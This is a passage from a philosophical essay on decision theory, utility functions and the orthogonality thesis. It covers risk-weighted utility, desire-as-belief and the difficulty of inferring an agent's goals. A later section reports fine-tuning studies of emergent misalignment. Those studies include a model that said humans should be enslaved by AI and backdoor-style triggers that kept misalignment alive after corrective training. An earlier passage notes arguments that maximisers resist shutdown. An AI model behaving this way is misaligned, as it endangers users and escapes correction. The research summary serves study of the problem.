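If the risk function r belongs to the procedure, a designer can replace the utility function U without changing r, and the formula will still produce a ranking. But a designer who wanted an agent to be cautious with lives and willing to take risks with paperclips could not get both by changing U alone, at least if U measures only how good each outcome is. Expected utility would not be a neutral default, because it sets r(p) = p, which is one attitude to risk among many.

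If r belongs to the agent's values, the designer supplies both U and r. The procedure can still be separated from the pair, but a utility function alone no longer fully describes what the agent wants. A proof that covers every U but assumes r(p) = p would cover only some possible goals.

Richard Pettigrew proposes avoiding the choice by building r into the utilities. He treats winning a particular bet as a different outcome from winning the same prize in another way, and adjusts its utility to include the risk weight. In the even bet on 0 or 100, winning contributes 25 and has a probability of 0.5, so its new utility is 25/0.5 = 50. Losing keeps a utility of 0, so the expected utility is still 25.

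Buchak objects that the new utilities do not match anything recognisable in the agent's preferences. The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, so losing and winning could equally have utilities of 100 and 200, which would give the bet a risk-weighted value of 125. The same method then assigns losing a new utility of 150 and winning only 100, so the agent appears to prefer losing. The new utilities also depend on the probabilities in each bet, so a designer who changed the agent's evidence would have to change its utility function as well.

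### Is caution about utility a mistake?

Some choices of r look unreasonable. If r(p) is 0 for every p below 1, the agent considers only the worst case. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) gives an example in which such an agent takes a guaranteed $1.01 over an option that pays either $1 or $10,001.01. Defenders of expected utility think any departure from r(p) = p is irrational.

Pettigrew argues that such departures make an agent worse at estimating what its options are worth. Suppose a correct bet on either side of a fair coin pays 100, a wrong bet pays 0, and not betting pays 50. An expected-utility maximiser values all three options at 50. A cautious agent with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the maximiser and 6,250 for the cautious agent.

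Buchak replies that adding up errors in this way assumes all errors matter equally, whereas the cautious agent minds overestimating a bad result more than underestimating a good one. She also says that an agent values options in order to rank them, not to predict how they will turn out, and that the cautious agent still picks a sensible option, since it declines to bet. She concedes, though, that an agent with r(p) = p² cannot be described as trying to estimate values accurately in the ordinary sense.

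A more troubling objection concerns choices over time. Suppose a coin lands tails and the agent gets 100 paperclips, or it lands heads and the agent gets either a certain 40 or an even chance of 100 or none, whichever it has chosen. If it has to choose before seeing the coin, an agent with r(p) = p² reasons as follows:

- The certain option gives at least 40, with an even chance of 100, so it is worth 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 55.
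- The gamble gives a 75% chance of 100, so it is worth 0.5625 × 100 = 56.25.

The agent chooses the gamble. But if it first saw the coin land heads, it would value the gamble at 25 and take the certain 40. An agent that foresees this will refuse to look at the coin, even if someone offers it a paperclip to look, because looking would be worth only 56 with the paperclip included.

Good's theorem therefore fails for this agent, even though the observation is free and the agent does not value ignorance for its own sake. Backward induction also fails, in that choosing the best continuation at each point no longer gives the policy that looks best at the start. The procedures described earlier accept every utility function, but their proofs depend on the decision rule.

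Rachael Briggs objects to risk-weighted utility with a similar case. The agent could have taken the extra paperclip, looked, and gambled anyway. That plan is worth 57.25 and gives one more paperclip than refusing to look, however the coins land. Buchak answers that if the agent can commit itself to a plan, it should take the paperclip, look, and gamble. If it can't, the better plan was never available, because its later self would have taken the certain 40. She compares this to two people who each do their best and still reach a result that both dislike. Critics of risk-weighted utility have to explain why an agent that cannot control its later choices should count those choices among its options.

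### Broome and Maurice

Decision rules compare outcomes, so someone first has to say when two outcomes are different. The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993) that this cannot be done without judging goals. He was arguing against moderate Humeans, who think no preference is irrational by itself but some combinations are.

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes Broome's example of a man named Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could go mountaineering. His preferences are circular, which violates transitivity, yet they make some sense.

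The usual solution is to describe the outcomes in more detail. "Staying home" becomes two outcomes, one in which Maurice has turned down Rome and one in which he has turned down mountaineering. His preferences are then no longer circular. From best to worst, he ranks home after turning down Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home after turning down mountaineering.

Bales's example of swapping fruit showed that the same method can explain away any circular preferences. If an agent may describe outcomes as finely as it likes, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices.

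Broome says we need a rule about which differences count in order to give transitivity some content. He suggests treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we could allow every distinction but require agents to be indifferent between outcomes that differ only in irrelevant ways. Either rule implies that certain preferences are irrational in themselves, which the moderate Humean denies. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". An extreme Humean accepts every pattern of preferences.

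If a difference in the number of paperclips in a distant galaxy cannot justify a preference, Broome's rule requires a paperclip maximiser to be indifferent to it. A maximiser that preferred more paperclips there would be at fault whether or not its preferences were consistent.

Such a rule is hard to state, though. Filipović imagines that Maurice has a different reason for disliking staying home after refusing a mountain trip. He would end up watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly. It is unclear whether feeling silly makes this a different outcome. To decide, we need to know whether the feeling makes the outcome worse, which is close to asking whether Maurice may rationally prefer to avoid it. Maurice might also ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

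### Humean replies

James Dreier defended the moderate Humean in 1996 by considering preferences that could never guide a choice. Maurice, for example, cannot choose between mountaineering and "home when the only alternative was Rome", because if mountaineering is on offer, Rome is not the only alternative. But he can imagine staying home without the cowardice of turning down mountaineering, and ask whether he would like that more than mountaineering. If he would, his finer ranking is transitive. If he would not, or if he simply never noticed that his preferences form a circle and doesn't care how the options are paired, his preferences are irrational. Transitivity therefore rules out some preferences without anyone having to say what Maurice should care about.

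In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) doubts that this test identifies the right cases. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because visiting Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. She would fail Dreier's test, since she prefers mountaineering to staying home even when Rome was the alternative to home, yet her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Dreier could reply that in her case the outcome to divide is Rome. But an agent might have to test every such pair to know which outcome to divide.

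Filipović worries, conversely, that the test is too easy to pass. He describes an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates certain shares when they are offered next to certain others. If Herb also prefers "Fiat offered next to Renault" to Volkswagen, he passes the test. Adding imaginary preferences of this kind makes any circle of preferences acceptable, but Herb's choices look no more sensible than before.

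Mamou's own defence is that decision theory already assumes a description that includes everything the agent cares about, so an agent cannot rescue an inconsistent ranking by adding details afterwards. He leaves it to a separate theory to determine which descriptions are acceptable. Filipović replies that Herb does care about how the shares are paired, so a complete description of his concerns would include the pairings and make him consistent. A separate theory could exclude them only by overriding what Herb cares about, which brings back Broome's problem.

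Dreier's test puts some limit on an agent that reports its preferences honestly. If Herb says, when asked, that Fiat next to Renault is no better than Volkswagen, then his preferences are inconsistent, and a finer description of the options does not remove the inconsistency. But an agent determined to keep its circular preferences can always give the answers it needs.

Broome's argument is less of a problem for someone who builds an agent than for someone who judges one. Backward induction takes a utility function over whole histories, and a history can record every option the agent turned down. The designer can make U depend on any of these details or none, without a rule about which ones matter. An observer who wants to show that an existing agent is incoherent must first choose how to describe the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) attributes to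 Broome the view that if the other options change how an agent sees an outcome, the description should include that, and otherwise they should make no difference.

Filipović proposes giving up the finer descriptions and accepting that transitivity applies only in some domains. Herb would be irrational because investing for profit requires a consistent ranking, but Maurice could rationally have intransitive preferences about holidays. This avoids a list of permitted preferences, but someone still has to decide which domains require consistency.

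### Desire as belief

Expected utility theory keeps probabilities and utilities separate. An opponent of Hume might object that a rational agent wants something to the extent that it believes the thing is good. If so, the agent's beliefs would determine its goal, and a rational paperclip maximiser that learned what was good would have to want it.

The philosopher David Lewis tried to refute a precise version of this idea in two papers, *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996). Bradley and List (2008), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, describe them as a defence of Hume's view that beliefs and desires play very different roles. Let A be any claim, such as "the machine runs tonight", and let G be the claim that A is good. The desire-as-belief thesis says that for every rational agent, whatever its probabilities,

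V(A) = P(G)

where V(A) measures how much the agent wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale excludes utility functions with no upper or lower limit, but any bounded one can be fitted to it.

Lewis's three-step proof from 1996 uses the evidential formula for V(A), the value of A. This formula averages the values of the different ways A could be true, weighted by their probabilities given A.

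1. Suppose the agent learns that A is true. V(A) does not change, because it was already calculated on the assumption that A is true. But the probability of G changes to P(G | A). If the thesis still holds after the agent learns A, then V(A) = P(G | A).
2. The thesis also held before the agent learned A, so V(A) = P(G). Therefore P(G | A) = P(G). In other words, whether A is good must be independent of whether A is true.
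3. This has to hold for every set of probabilities a rational agent could have, but ordinary evidence can destroy the independence.

For example, suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the machine running and 1/2 to its being good if the machine runs, and treats the two questions as independent. Each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4, so P(G) and P(G | A) are both 1/2. A reliable engineer then says that the machine will run, or that it would be good if it did, or both. This eliminates the combination in which the machine stays off and running it would not be good. The other three now have a probability of 1/3 each, so P(G) has risen to 2/3 while P(G | A) is still 1/2, and V(A) cannot equal both, as the thesis requires.

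Hájek and Pettit note that it does not help to require only that the desire be close or proportional to the belief. The two probabilities can differ greatly, and either can be the larger one.

### Replies to Lewis

According to Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, most critics accept the proof but think it does less damage than it seems to. Campbell argues instead that it rests on a false assumption. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that one of Lewis's premises, that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged, conflicts with the standard version of the decision theory he was using. Without relying on that premise, the paper still refutes every version of the thesis on which there are only two levels of goodness.

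Huw Price's reply, in *Defending Desire-as-Belief* (1989), was that desire should match conditional belief:

V(A) = P(G | A)

This avoids the contradiction because it never requires P(G) and P(G | A) to be equal. In the example, V(A) is 1/2 both before and after the engineer speaks. It also seems natural to say, since someone deciding whether to want A should ask how good things would be if A were true.

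But if G is the same claim for every agent, the revised thesis preserves the connection between desire and goodness by allowing only one utility function. Let A describe every detail of a possible world, including whether that world is good. The probability of G given A must then be 1 or 0, whatever else the agent believes. All rational agents must therefore assign the same value to each completely described world, and their beliefs affect only which world they expect to be in.

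Broome, in *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), recommends a version with many degrees of goodness, on which an agent wants something to the extent of its expected goodness. He argues that this is consistent with decision theory and that both Humeans and their opponents can accept it. A Humean could take "goodness" to mean whatever the agent ultimately values, while an opponent could take it to be the same for everyone. *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* raises a further difficulty by showing that this thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

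Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), prove a stronger version of Lewis's result but also suggest ways around it. One is to say that it applies only to extremely idealised agents. Another is to adopt a form of causal decision theory. If V(A) depends on what A would bring about, Lewis can't simply calculate it from what the agent would believe on learning A. Lewis was a causal decision theorist about which actions to choose, but, as Hájek and Pettit explain, he thought the evidential formula was right for how desirable a state of affairs is. In Newcomb's problem, for example, winning $1 million is highly desirable even for an agent that will take both boxes and can do nothing to get it.

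Hájek and Pettit argue against the assumption that G stays the same when the agent's probabilities change. On some theories, "A is good" means roughly "I approve of A", so the claim it expresses depends on who is speaking and when. When the engineer speaks, the agent's state of mind changes, and "A is good" may then express a new claim whose probability still equals V(A). They find the same pattern in theories of right action. If the right action is the one that maximises expected goodness by the agent's own probabilities, the claim expressed by "this is right" depends on those probabilities.

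Lewis anticipated this reply and thought that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory". If G can be any claim with the right probability, one is nearly always available, and nothing makes it a claim about objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that theories of right action put real limits on what G can be. Another worry is that if one person means only that they approve of something, and another means only that they don't, they aren't contradicting each other. Hájek and Pettit reply that if both expect similar minds to reach the same attitudes, a difference between their attitudes still suggests that one of them has gone wrong.

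Lewis's proof gives a reason to supply probabilities and utilities to a decision procedure separately. An agent that set its desire for each thing equal to its probability for some fixed claim about that thing could not revise its beliefs in the ordinary way. But Price's version also keeps the two inputs separate, and it allows only one rational utility function. If a designer replaced that function with the paperclip function, the procedure would still run. Someone who accepts Price's version would say that the agent then has the wrong goal, and Lewis's proof does not show otherwise.

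## Telling values from procedure in agents that already exist

The designer of an agent can often read its utility function, replace it, and watch the behaviour change. Armstrong noted that humans and neural networks do not come with a separate utility function. An observer usually has only their behaviour from which to infer both their goals and how well they pursue them.

### Every policy maximises something

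Any policy maximises expected utility for some utility function. If the policy is deterministic, one such function gives a history a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one the policy would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, and no history scores higher. A robot that always presses the left of two buttons therefore maximises expected utility under such a function, whatever the buttons do. If the policy chooses actions at random, a function that gives every history the same utility works.

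The function is only the policy in another form. Finding the utility of a history requires running the policy and comparing its output with that history, so the function can't predict anything the policy doesn't already predict.

Suppose a robot knows that its left button makes 500 paperclips in the morning and its right button makes 600, and that the amounts swap in the evening. It presses left both times. If its utility can depend on which button it pressed, a function that gives one point for each left press explains both choices. If its utility depends only on how many paperclips each shift produces, the robot must be indifferent between 500 and 600. If its utility must also rise with the number of paperclips, no function fits, because the robot chose 500 over 600 in the morning. Saying that an agent has a utility function therefore doesn't rule out any behavior until someone restricts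 what the function can depend on.

Some people argue that a very capable AI system will be dangerous. They expect it to avoid choices that humans can see are self-defeating, so it will look to us like an expected-utility maximiser. They add that such maximisers gather resources and resist being switched off. Critics accept that the system will look like a maximiser but deny that it must therefore be dangerous. A robot whose motors run on random numbers also maximises some utility function, but it has no use for resources. The danger comes from agents that try to bring about particular states of the world, and coherence alone doesn't make an agent do that.

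One reply is that coherence arguments were always conditional: if an agent cares about outcomes, it should weigh them by expected utility. Another is that evolution and most training methods select agents by their results. An animal that wasted its energy running in circles would leave few descendants, even if it valued doing so. A third is that a table listing an arbitrary action for every long history would not fit in the universe, so any agent that people can build must have a much shorter description. This last reply still allows an agent that twitches at random, since "twitch at random" is a very short description. The critics accept that selection by results is a good reason to expect systems that care about outcomes, but they add that this reason comes from how people make AI systems and not from any coherence theorem.

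### Planners and rewards

The button example assumed that the robot knew what each button did. If it didn't, it might want as many paperclips as possible but be confused about how to get them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study the general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function, which gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees the policy and has to guess the planner and the reward function.

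Suppose a clerk has two buttons, one that makes a paperclip and one that shreds a paperclip, and she always presses the first. At least three descriptions fit her behavior.

| Planner | Reward for making | Reward for shredding | What the clerk is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | −1 | She likes paperclips and acts perfectly |
| Minimiser: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | She hates paperclips and always does the worst thing she can |
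| Habit: makes paperclips whatever the reward | Anything | Anything | She could want anything, and it makes no difference |

Watching her for longer doesn't help. If someone swaps the buttons and she switches too, that rules out a habit of pressing the left button, but not a habit of pressing whichever button makes paperclips. The problem remains even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one step, using a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy.

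The three descriptions differ only in how the clerk would act if given a new reward function. If the new function gave 1 for shredding and −1 for making, a maximiser would shred, while a minimiser or a clerk acting from habit would make paperclips. If the two values were swapped, only the minimiser would shred. Two replacements are therefore enough to identify the planner. A designer can run this test on a controller that takes its reward as an input, but nobody can run it on the clerk.

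*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that draws on the same result, compares the problem with physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions, no data will favour one over the other, but this is harmless because either can be used to predict. Rival accounts of someone's preferences aren't interchangeable, because an assistant would bring the clerk more wire if it thought she liked paperclips and shred her stock if it thought she hated them.

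Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible. The loss is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the assistant obtains. In the clerk's case, the largest loss on one choice is 2, from getting −1 when 1 was available. An assistant that always makes paperclips loses 2 if she hates them. An assistant that chooses by coin toss gets 0 on average, so its average loss is 1 whatever her tastes, and no other policy guarantees a smaller loss.

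A change in an agent's beliefs can be offset by a change in its goals in a similar way. Suppose the machine in the earlier wire example jams only on bad days, when running it fast makes 200 paperclips instead of 1,000. An agent that thinks good and bad days are equally likely, and counts every paperclip the same, values running fast at 600 and running slowly at 500, as before.

A second agent thinks nine days in ten are bad, but cares nine times as much about a paperclip made on a good day. Suppose it counts each paperclip as 5 on a good day and 5/9 on a bad one. It then values the options as follows:

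- Fast: 0.1 × 1,000 × 5 + 0.9 × 200 × 5/9 = 500 + 100 = 600
- Slowly: 0.1 × 500 × 5 + 0.9 × 500 × 5/9 = 250 + 250 = 500

The second agent's weights exactly cancel its unusual probabilities, so the two agents will agree about every way of running the machine. If the records show that half of all days are bad, the second agent has a false belief, but the observer can't detect it from these choices. The observer would have to ask the agent, or offer it a bet on whether a day will be good or bad, with a prize it values equally on both kinds of day. To choose such a prize, the observer must already know something about the agent's values.

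### Why the simplest description isn't enough

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. AIXI does this by giving more weight to shorter programs. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same measure, the length of the shortest program, and argue that it does not pick out the right description of an agent.

Suppose the shortest program for everything the clerk would ever do is a million bits long. Any planner and reward that fit her behaviour are enough to compute it, so together they can't be much shorter than a million bits. The habit description consists of her policy, an instruction to ignore the reward, and a reward of 0 for everything. That might add a hundred bits, which puts it among the simplest descriptions. Another simple description pairs a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with the trivial utility function, which gives her a reward of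 1 for doing whatever her policy says and 0 for anything else.

A programmer can turn the maximiser into the minimiser by changing "highest" to "lowest" and reversing the sign of the reward, which changes the program's length by a few bits at most. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a few bits could still strongly favour one description, but which one depends on the programming language, not on the clerk. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could invent a language in which the correct description is the shortest. To do so on purpose, the inventor would already need to know which description was correct.

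They also conjecture that a sensible description of a real person, with believable goals and biases, is longer than the degenerate ones. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for something. A full description would have to specify the size of the effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, participants changed their minds about the Allais paradox after hearing an argument.

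Simplicity would not favour a sensible description over the degenerate ones even if the shortest program for a person's behaviour contained something like goals and biases. The sensible description would then add little length to that program, but it would only be about as short as the degenerate descriptions and the minimiser.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting computing time as well as length doesn't exclude the habit description, because that description runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated excludes the simplest degenerate pairs, but it still allows a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

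### Assumptions that do help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what the agent is likely to want or what counts as acting reasonably. A common one is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses better actions more often than worse ones. This excludes the minimiser, but it leads the observer to misread systematic mistakes. If the clerk makes the same blunder every day, the observer will conclude that she likes the result. Some researchers therefore build particular biases into their model of the agent, such as planning only a few steps ahead. Another approach starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the agent's behaviour.

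People seem to share many such assumptions, since they judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree.

An observer who can look inside the agent may need fewer. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. If her decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below one half, she wants to charm him.

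This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the procedure represent. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might represent something else, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

The need for assumptions is a problem for both sides of the dispute about strange goals. Suppose a man spends every evening making paperclips. One friend says he is lonely and has found a hopeless way of dealing with it, which assumes a goal he isn't achieving and a faulty planner. Another says he loves paperclips and is going about it sensibly, which assumes a good planner and a goal chosen to match. If he stops whenever a visitor arrives, loneliness looks more likely, but only if we assume he tends to do what he wants when he gets the chance.

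The distinction between formal and substantive errors is harder to apply to existing agents than to designed ones. An observer can identify a planning error without judging whether the agent's goal is good, but must first decide what the goal is. This difficulty doesn't arise for the hypothetical paperclip maximiser, because its inventors stipulate its goal.

### Evolved agents

How far goals and abilities are separate in real agents is partly an empirical question. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that in living things they are not separate at all, and that "intelligence is inherently value-laden". Natural selection removes animals that eat poisonous berries, but a bitter taste makes an animal spit the berry out first. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, Heylighen calls such a mechanism a vicarious selector, because it stands in for natural selection.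 The taste is both a prediction that the berry will cause illness and a judgement that it is bad, so nobody could reverse the animal's attitude to poison without changing its perception.

Heylighen adds that an agent needs values to think efficiently. A chess game with about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible continuations, and the real world has far more. An agent can't check them all, so it has to ignore whatever is irrelevant, and it uses its many values to judge what is relevant. He concludes that the possibilities would overwhelm an agent devoted to a single utility function.

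That conclusion doesn't follow from the chess example. Chess programs have a single goal, and they beat every human player by using shortcuts suited to winning. The example supports Christiano's suspicion that efficient agents depend on such shortcuts, but shortcuts can also be suited to making paperclips. Heylighen gives a conceptual argument, not an experiment, and his evidence about evolution concerns agents that natural selection shaped for survival.

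According to a related position, which appeared in 2024 under the name "obliqueness", more intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making different agents' values converge. This contradicts both the view that an agent's values are independent of its intelligence and the view, called diagonality, that all agents converge on the same values as they become more intelligent.

One argument that an agent's values can't be cleanly separated from its reasoning is that exact expected-utility maximisation takes far more computation than a limited agent has, so the form of its preferences will vary with its intelligence. Another is that people who think more about a puzzle tend to revise their values to remove arbitrary distinctions, such as one between a person and an exact copy. A third uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through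 a market of betting programs. A theorem prover settles the bets it can. Some statements can never be settled, and their probabilities can end up almost anywhere, but the algorithm keeps revising them to fit its other beliefs. These probabilities therefore neither converge on one answer, as ordinary beliefs should, nor stay fixed, as a final goal is supposed to.

The position also relies on the fact that an observer can explain the same choices with different combinations of beliefs and values, as in the example of good and bad days. This part is weaker, because an agent can store its probabilities and its utility function in separate files even if nobody can reconstruct them from its choices. The other arguments are informal, as the position's proponent admits, and concern what intelligent agents tend to be like. Obliqueness accepts that highly intelligent agents could have many different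 goals.

### Fine-tuning experiments

Large language models, which learn by predicting text that people have written, provide some direct evidence. Heylighen thinks that such a model absorbs human values along with human knowledge, so the two can't be separated. His example is the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is", which a model trained on ordinary writing is practically certain not to finish with approval.

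Fine-tuning experiments, in which researchers train a finished model further on a small set of examples, make this look less secure. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The figures here come from Nature Asia's press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training and did so more than 80% of the time afterwards. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that humans should be enslaved by AI.

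The effect seems to depend on what the flawed code implies about its author. *Emergent Misalignment*, the 2025 paper that first reported the effect, found that it disappears if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on secure code doesn't produce it either, according to the summary of the experiments in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The researchers could also make the model misaligned only when a prompt contained a trigger.

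Later studies repeated the main result and found that its size varies. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) retrained GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on a test of truthfulness, and 13.4 on a general alignment test. It then tested models from four families, with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more, with a correlation of −0.60. The paper also cites earlier work that found no effect in Qwen3-32B.

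*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure code with matched training on secure code in four model families. It asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and alignment fell after insecure training in all four families. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but varies by question. The model's internal activity on the same questions before fine-tuning partly predicted which answers would go wrong.

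Repairing the values is harder than the standard tests suggest. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Misaligned answers fell almost to zero on the usual questions. But when coding instructions in the prompt made it resemble the insecure-code training, the model still gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

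These results count against a clean separation between values and everything else, because training on one kind of task changed the model's answers on quite different subjects. But they also count against Heylighen's view that a language model's knowledge keeps its values stable. After brief training, the model had much worse values but could still write code and discuss philosophy in full sentences. It is less clear how much of its skill it kept, because the tests above measure alignment and honesty rather than ability.

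The biological and experimental evidence concerns the kinds of agents that evolution and current training methods tend to produce. If every animal and every language model had values tangled up with its abilities, a new agent made the same way would probably have such values too. But an agent made another way might not, as backward induction already shows for small problems. The evidence matters more for Yudkowsky's strong orthogonality thesis, because the agents that handle large problems efficiently have mostly come from evolution or training.

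## From general procedures to the claim that an unusual goal is no error

General decision procedures, which accept any utility function in some class, support an argument that a strange goal need not involve a mistake, at least not a formal one. Evolution and current training methods may produce agents whose values and abilities are hard to separate, but that wouldn't make any particular value a mistake.

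1. Some procedure commits no formal error, whichever utility function in C it receives.
2. If a goal in C required a formal error, the procedure would commit that error when it received that goal.
3. Therefore no goal in C requires a formal error.

A goal requires an error only if every possible agent with that goal makes the error, so one possible agent that has the goal without making the error is enough to show that the goal doesn't require it. Similarly, one left-handed person who spells perfectly shows that left-handedness doesn't require bad spelling, however badly other left-handed people spell.

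For backward induction, C contains every utility function on the end histories of a finite tree. The proof of optimality rules out planning errors, and ranking every option by a single number rules out circular preferences. The procedure does not rule out mistaken beliefs, because it takes its probabilities as inputs, so the first premise is true only if someone supplies reasonable ones. Probabilities that are reasonable for an agent that wants to make paperclips are also reasonable for one that wants to destroy them, so a designer can keep the probabilities fixed and change only U.

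The argument covers only having a goal, and achieving some goals can require an error. The earlier agent that wants to believe a box contains steel can have this goal and plan for it without error, but if the evidence points to copper, it can achieve the goal only by acquiring a badly formed belief. The argument also doesn't cover goals that no utility function expresses. For large problems, it shows only that an agent with unlimited computing power could avoid formal errors.

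People often draw the stronger conclusion that an agent with a strange goal need not be making any mistake. This requires the further premise that all errors are formal. The proof for backward induction can't support that premise, because it uses U to compare policies and never compares U with anything else. Someone who believes in substantive errors can accept all three steps above and still say that the procedure, when its goal is paperclips, flawlessly pursues something no agent has reason to want.

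### What the argument leaves open

Suppose a man fills his house with bottle caps because he believes they cure disease. His final goal is health, and he wants the caps only as a means to it. The argument doesn't show that he is free of error, because a decision procedure with the same final goal and reasonable probabilities would not collect bottle caps.

Suppose a doctor then convinces the man that the caps cure nothing, but he still wants them for their own sake. Collecting them is now a final goal, and the argument applies to it. He could have this goal without making any formal error, but he acquired it through one. A paperclip maximiser whose designer meant to type "thumbtacks" also has its goal because of a mistake, although the mistake was the designer's.

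The argument doesn't make all goals equally good either. Hume writes that when a passion involves neither a false supposition nor inadequate means, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn it". If he is right, reason no more supports collecting bottle caps than it rules it out. Someone can accept the argument and still think curing malaria is a far better goal than collecting caps, since a goal can be cruel or trivial without containing a formal error.

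Moral relativism doesn't follow either. According to Arbital, the orthogonality thesis describes which agents are possible and doesn't imply that all moralities are equally uncertain. A person who thinks there is one true morality can accept that someone could build a machine that ignores it, just as a person who thinks "necessary" has one correct spelling can accept that someone could write a program that always misspells it.

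The thesis does conflict with one view about morality, which Arbital calls universalist moral internalism. On this view, anyone who understands what is right must be motivated to do it. A defender has to find a hidden flaw in the case for paperclip maximisers, deny that such an agent is really intelligent, or say that it doesn't truly understand what is right, even if it can predict exactly what people will say about right and wrong. A defender who insists that a true moral argument must move everyone, and admits that none would move a paperclip maximiser, ends up with nihilism.

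### An agent that answers only factual questions

Yudkowsky argues on the Arbital page that if a paperclip maximiser took a person apart for raw material, we would misdescribe it by saying that it wrongly valued paperclips above human life. The agent needs to answer only two factual questions: how many paperclips a policy would produce, and which policy would produce a lot of them. If it concludes that taking the person apart will lead to more paperclips, it may be correct, and it has reached no conclusion about what the person is worth.

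Yudkowsky contrasts this with a view in which the agent has its own theory of value, with paperclips at the top. On that view, one can ask why such an intelligent agent can't see that human values are better justified than its own, and the debate about goals becomes a debate about standards of justification. On his account, the agent has no standard of justification to defend. When it considers rewriting its code, it judges the new code by how many paperclips it would produce, not by whether it is justified.

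We therefore can't learn anything about value by watching the agent. Its success in making paperclips would be no evidence that making them is as well justified as protecting life, even if that were true.

On Yudkowsky's account, a paperclip maximiser has no false beliefs about value, but it could still be making a mistake. A driver who never checks the mirror has no false belief about the car behind, and is still driving badly. Whether the maximiser neglects something in a similar way depends on whether there are reasons it ought to consider. Yudkowsky's account describes what the agent calculates, so it can't show whether such reasons exist.

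### The same argument for an absurd prior

Backward induction also accepts any coherent set of probabilities, including absurd ones. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines minds that think something becomes less likely each time it happens. They keep using this way of thinking because it has never worked for them before.

Suppose an agent watches a paperclip machine and estimates the chance that the next run will succeed. Laplace's rule, a common method, is to add 1 to the number of successes and divide by the number of runs plus 2. A reversing agent does the same calculation with the number of failures in place of the number of successes.

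| Runs so far, all successful | Chance of success next time, Laplace's rule | Chance of success next time, reversing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 8 | 90% | 10% |
| 98 | 99% | 1% |

The reversing rule is coherent. It gives a probability for the next run after every possible record, and multiplying these probabilities gives a consistent prior over all sequences of runs. An agent that uses this prior learns from evidence as probability theory requires.

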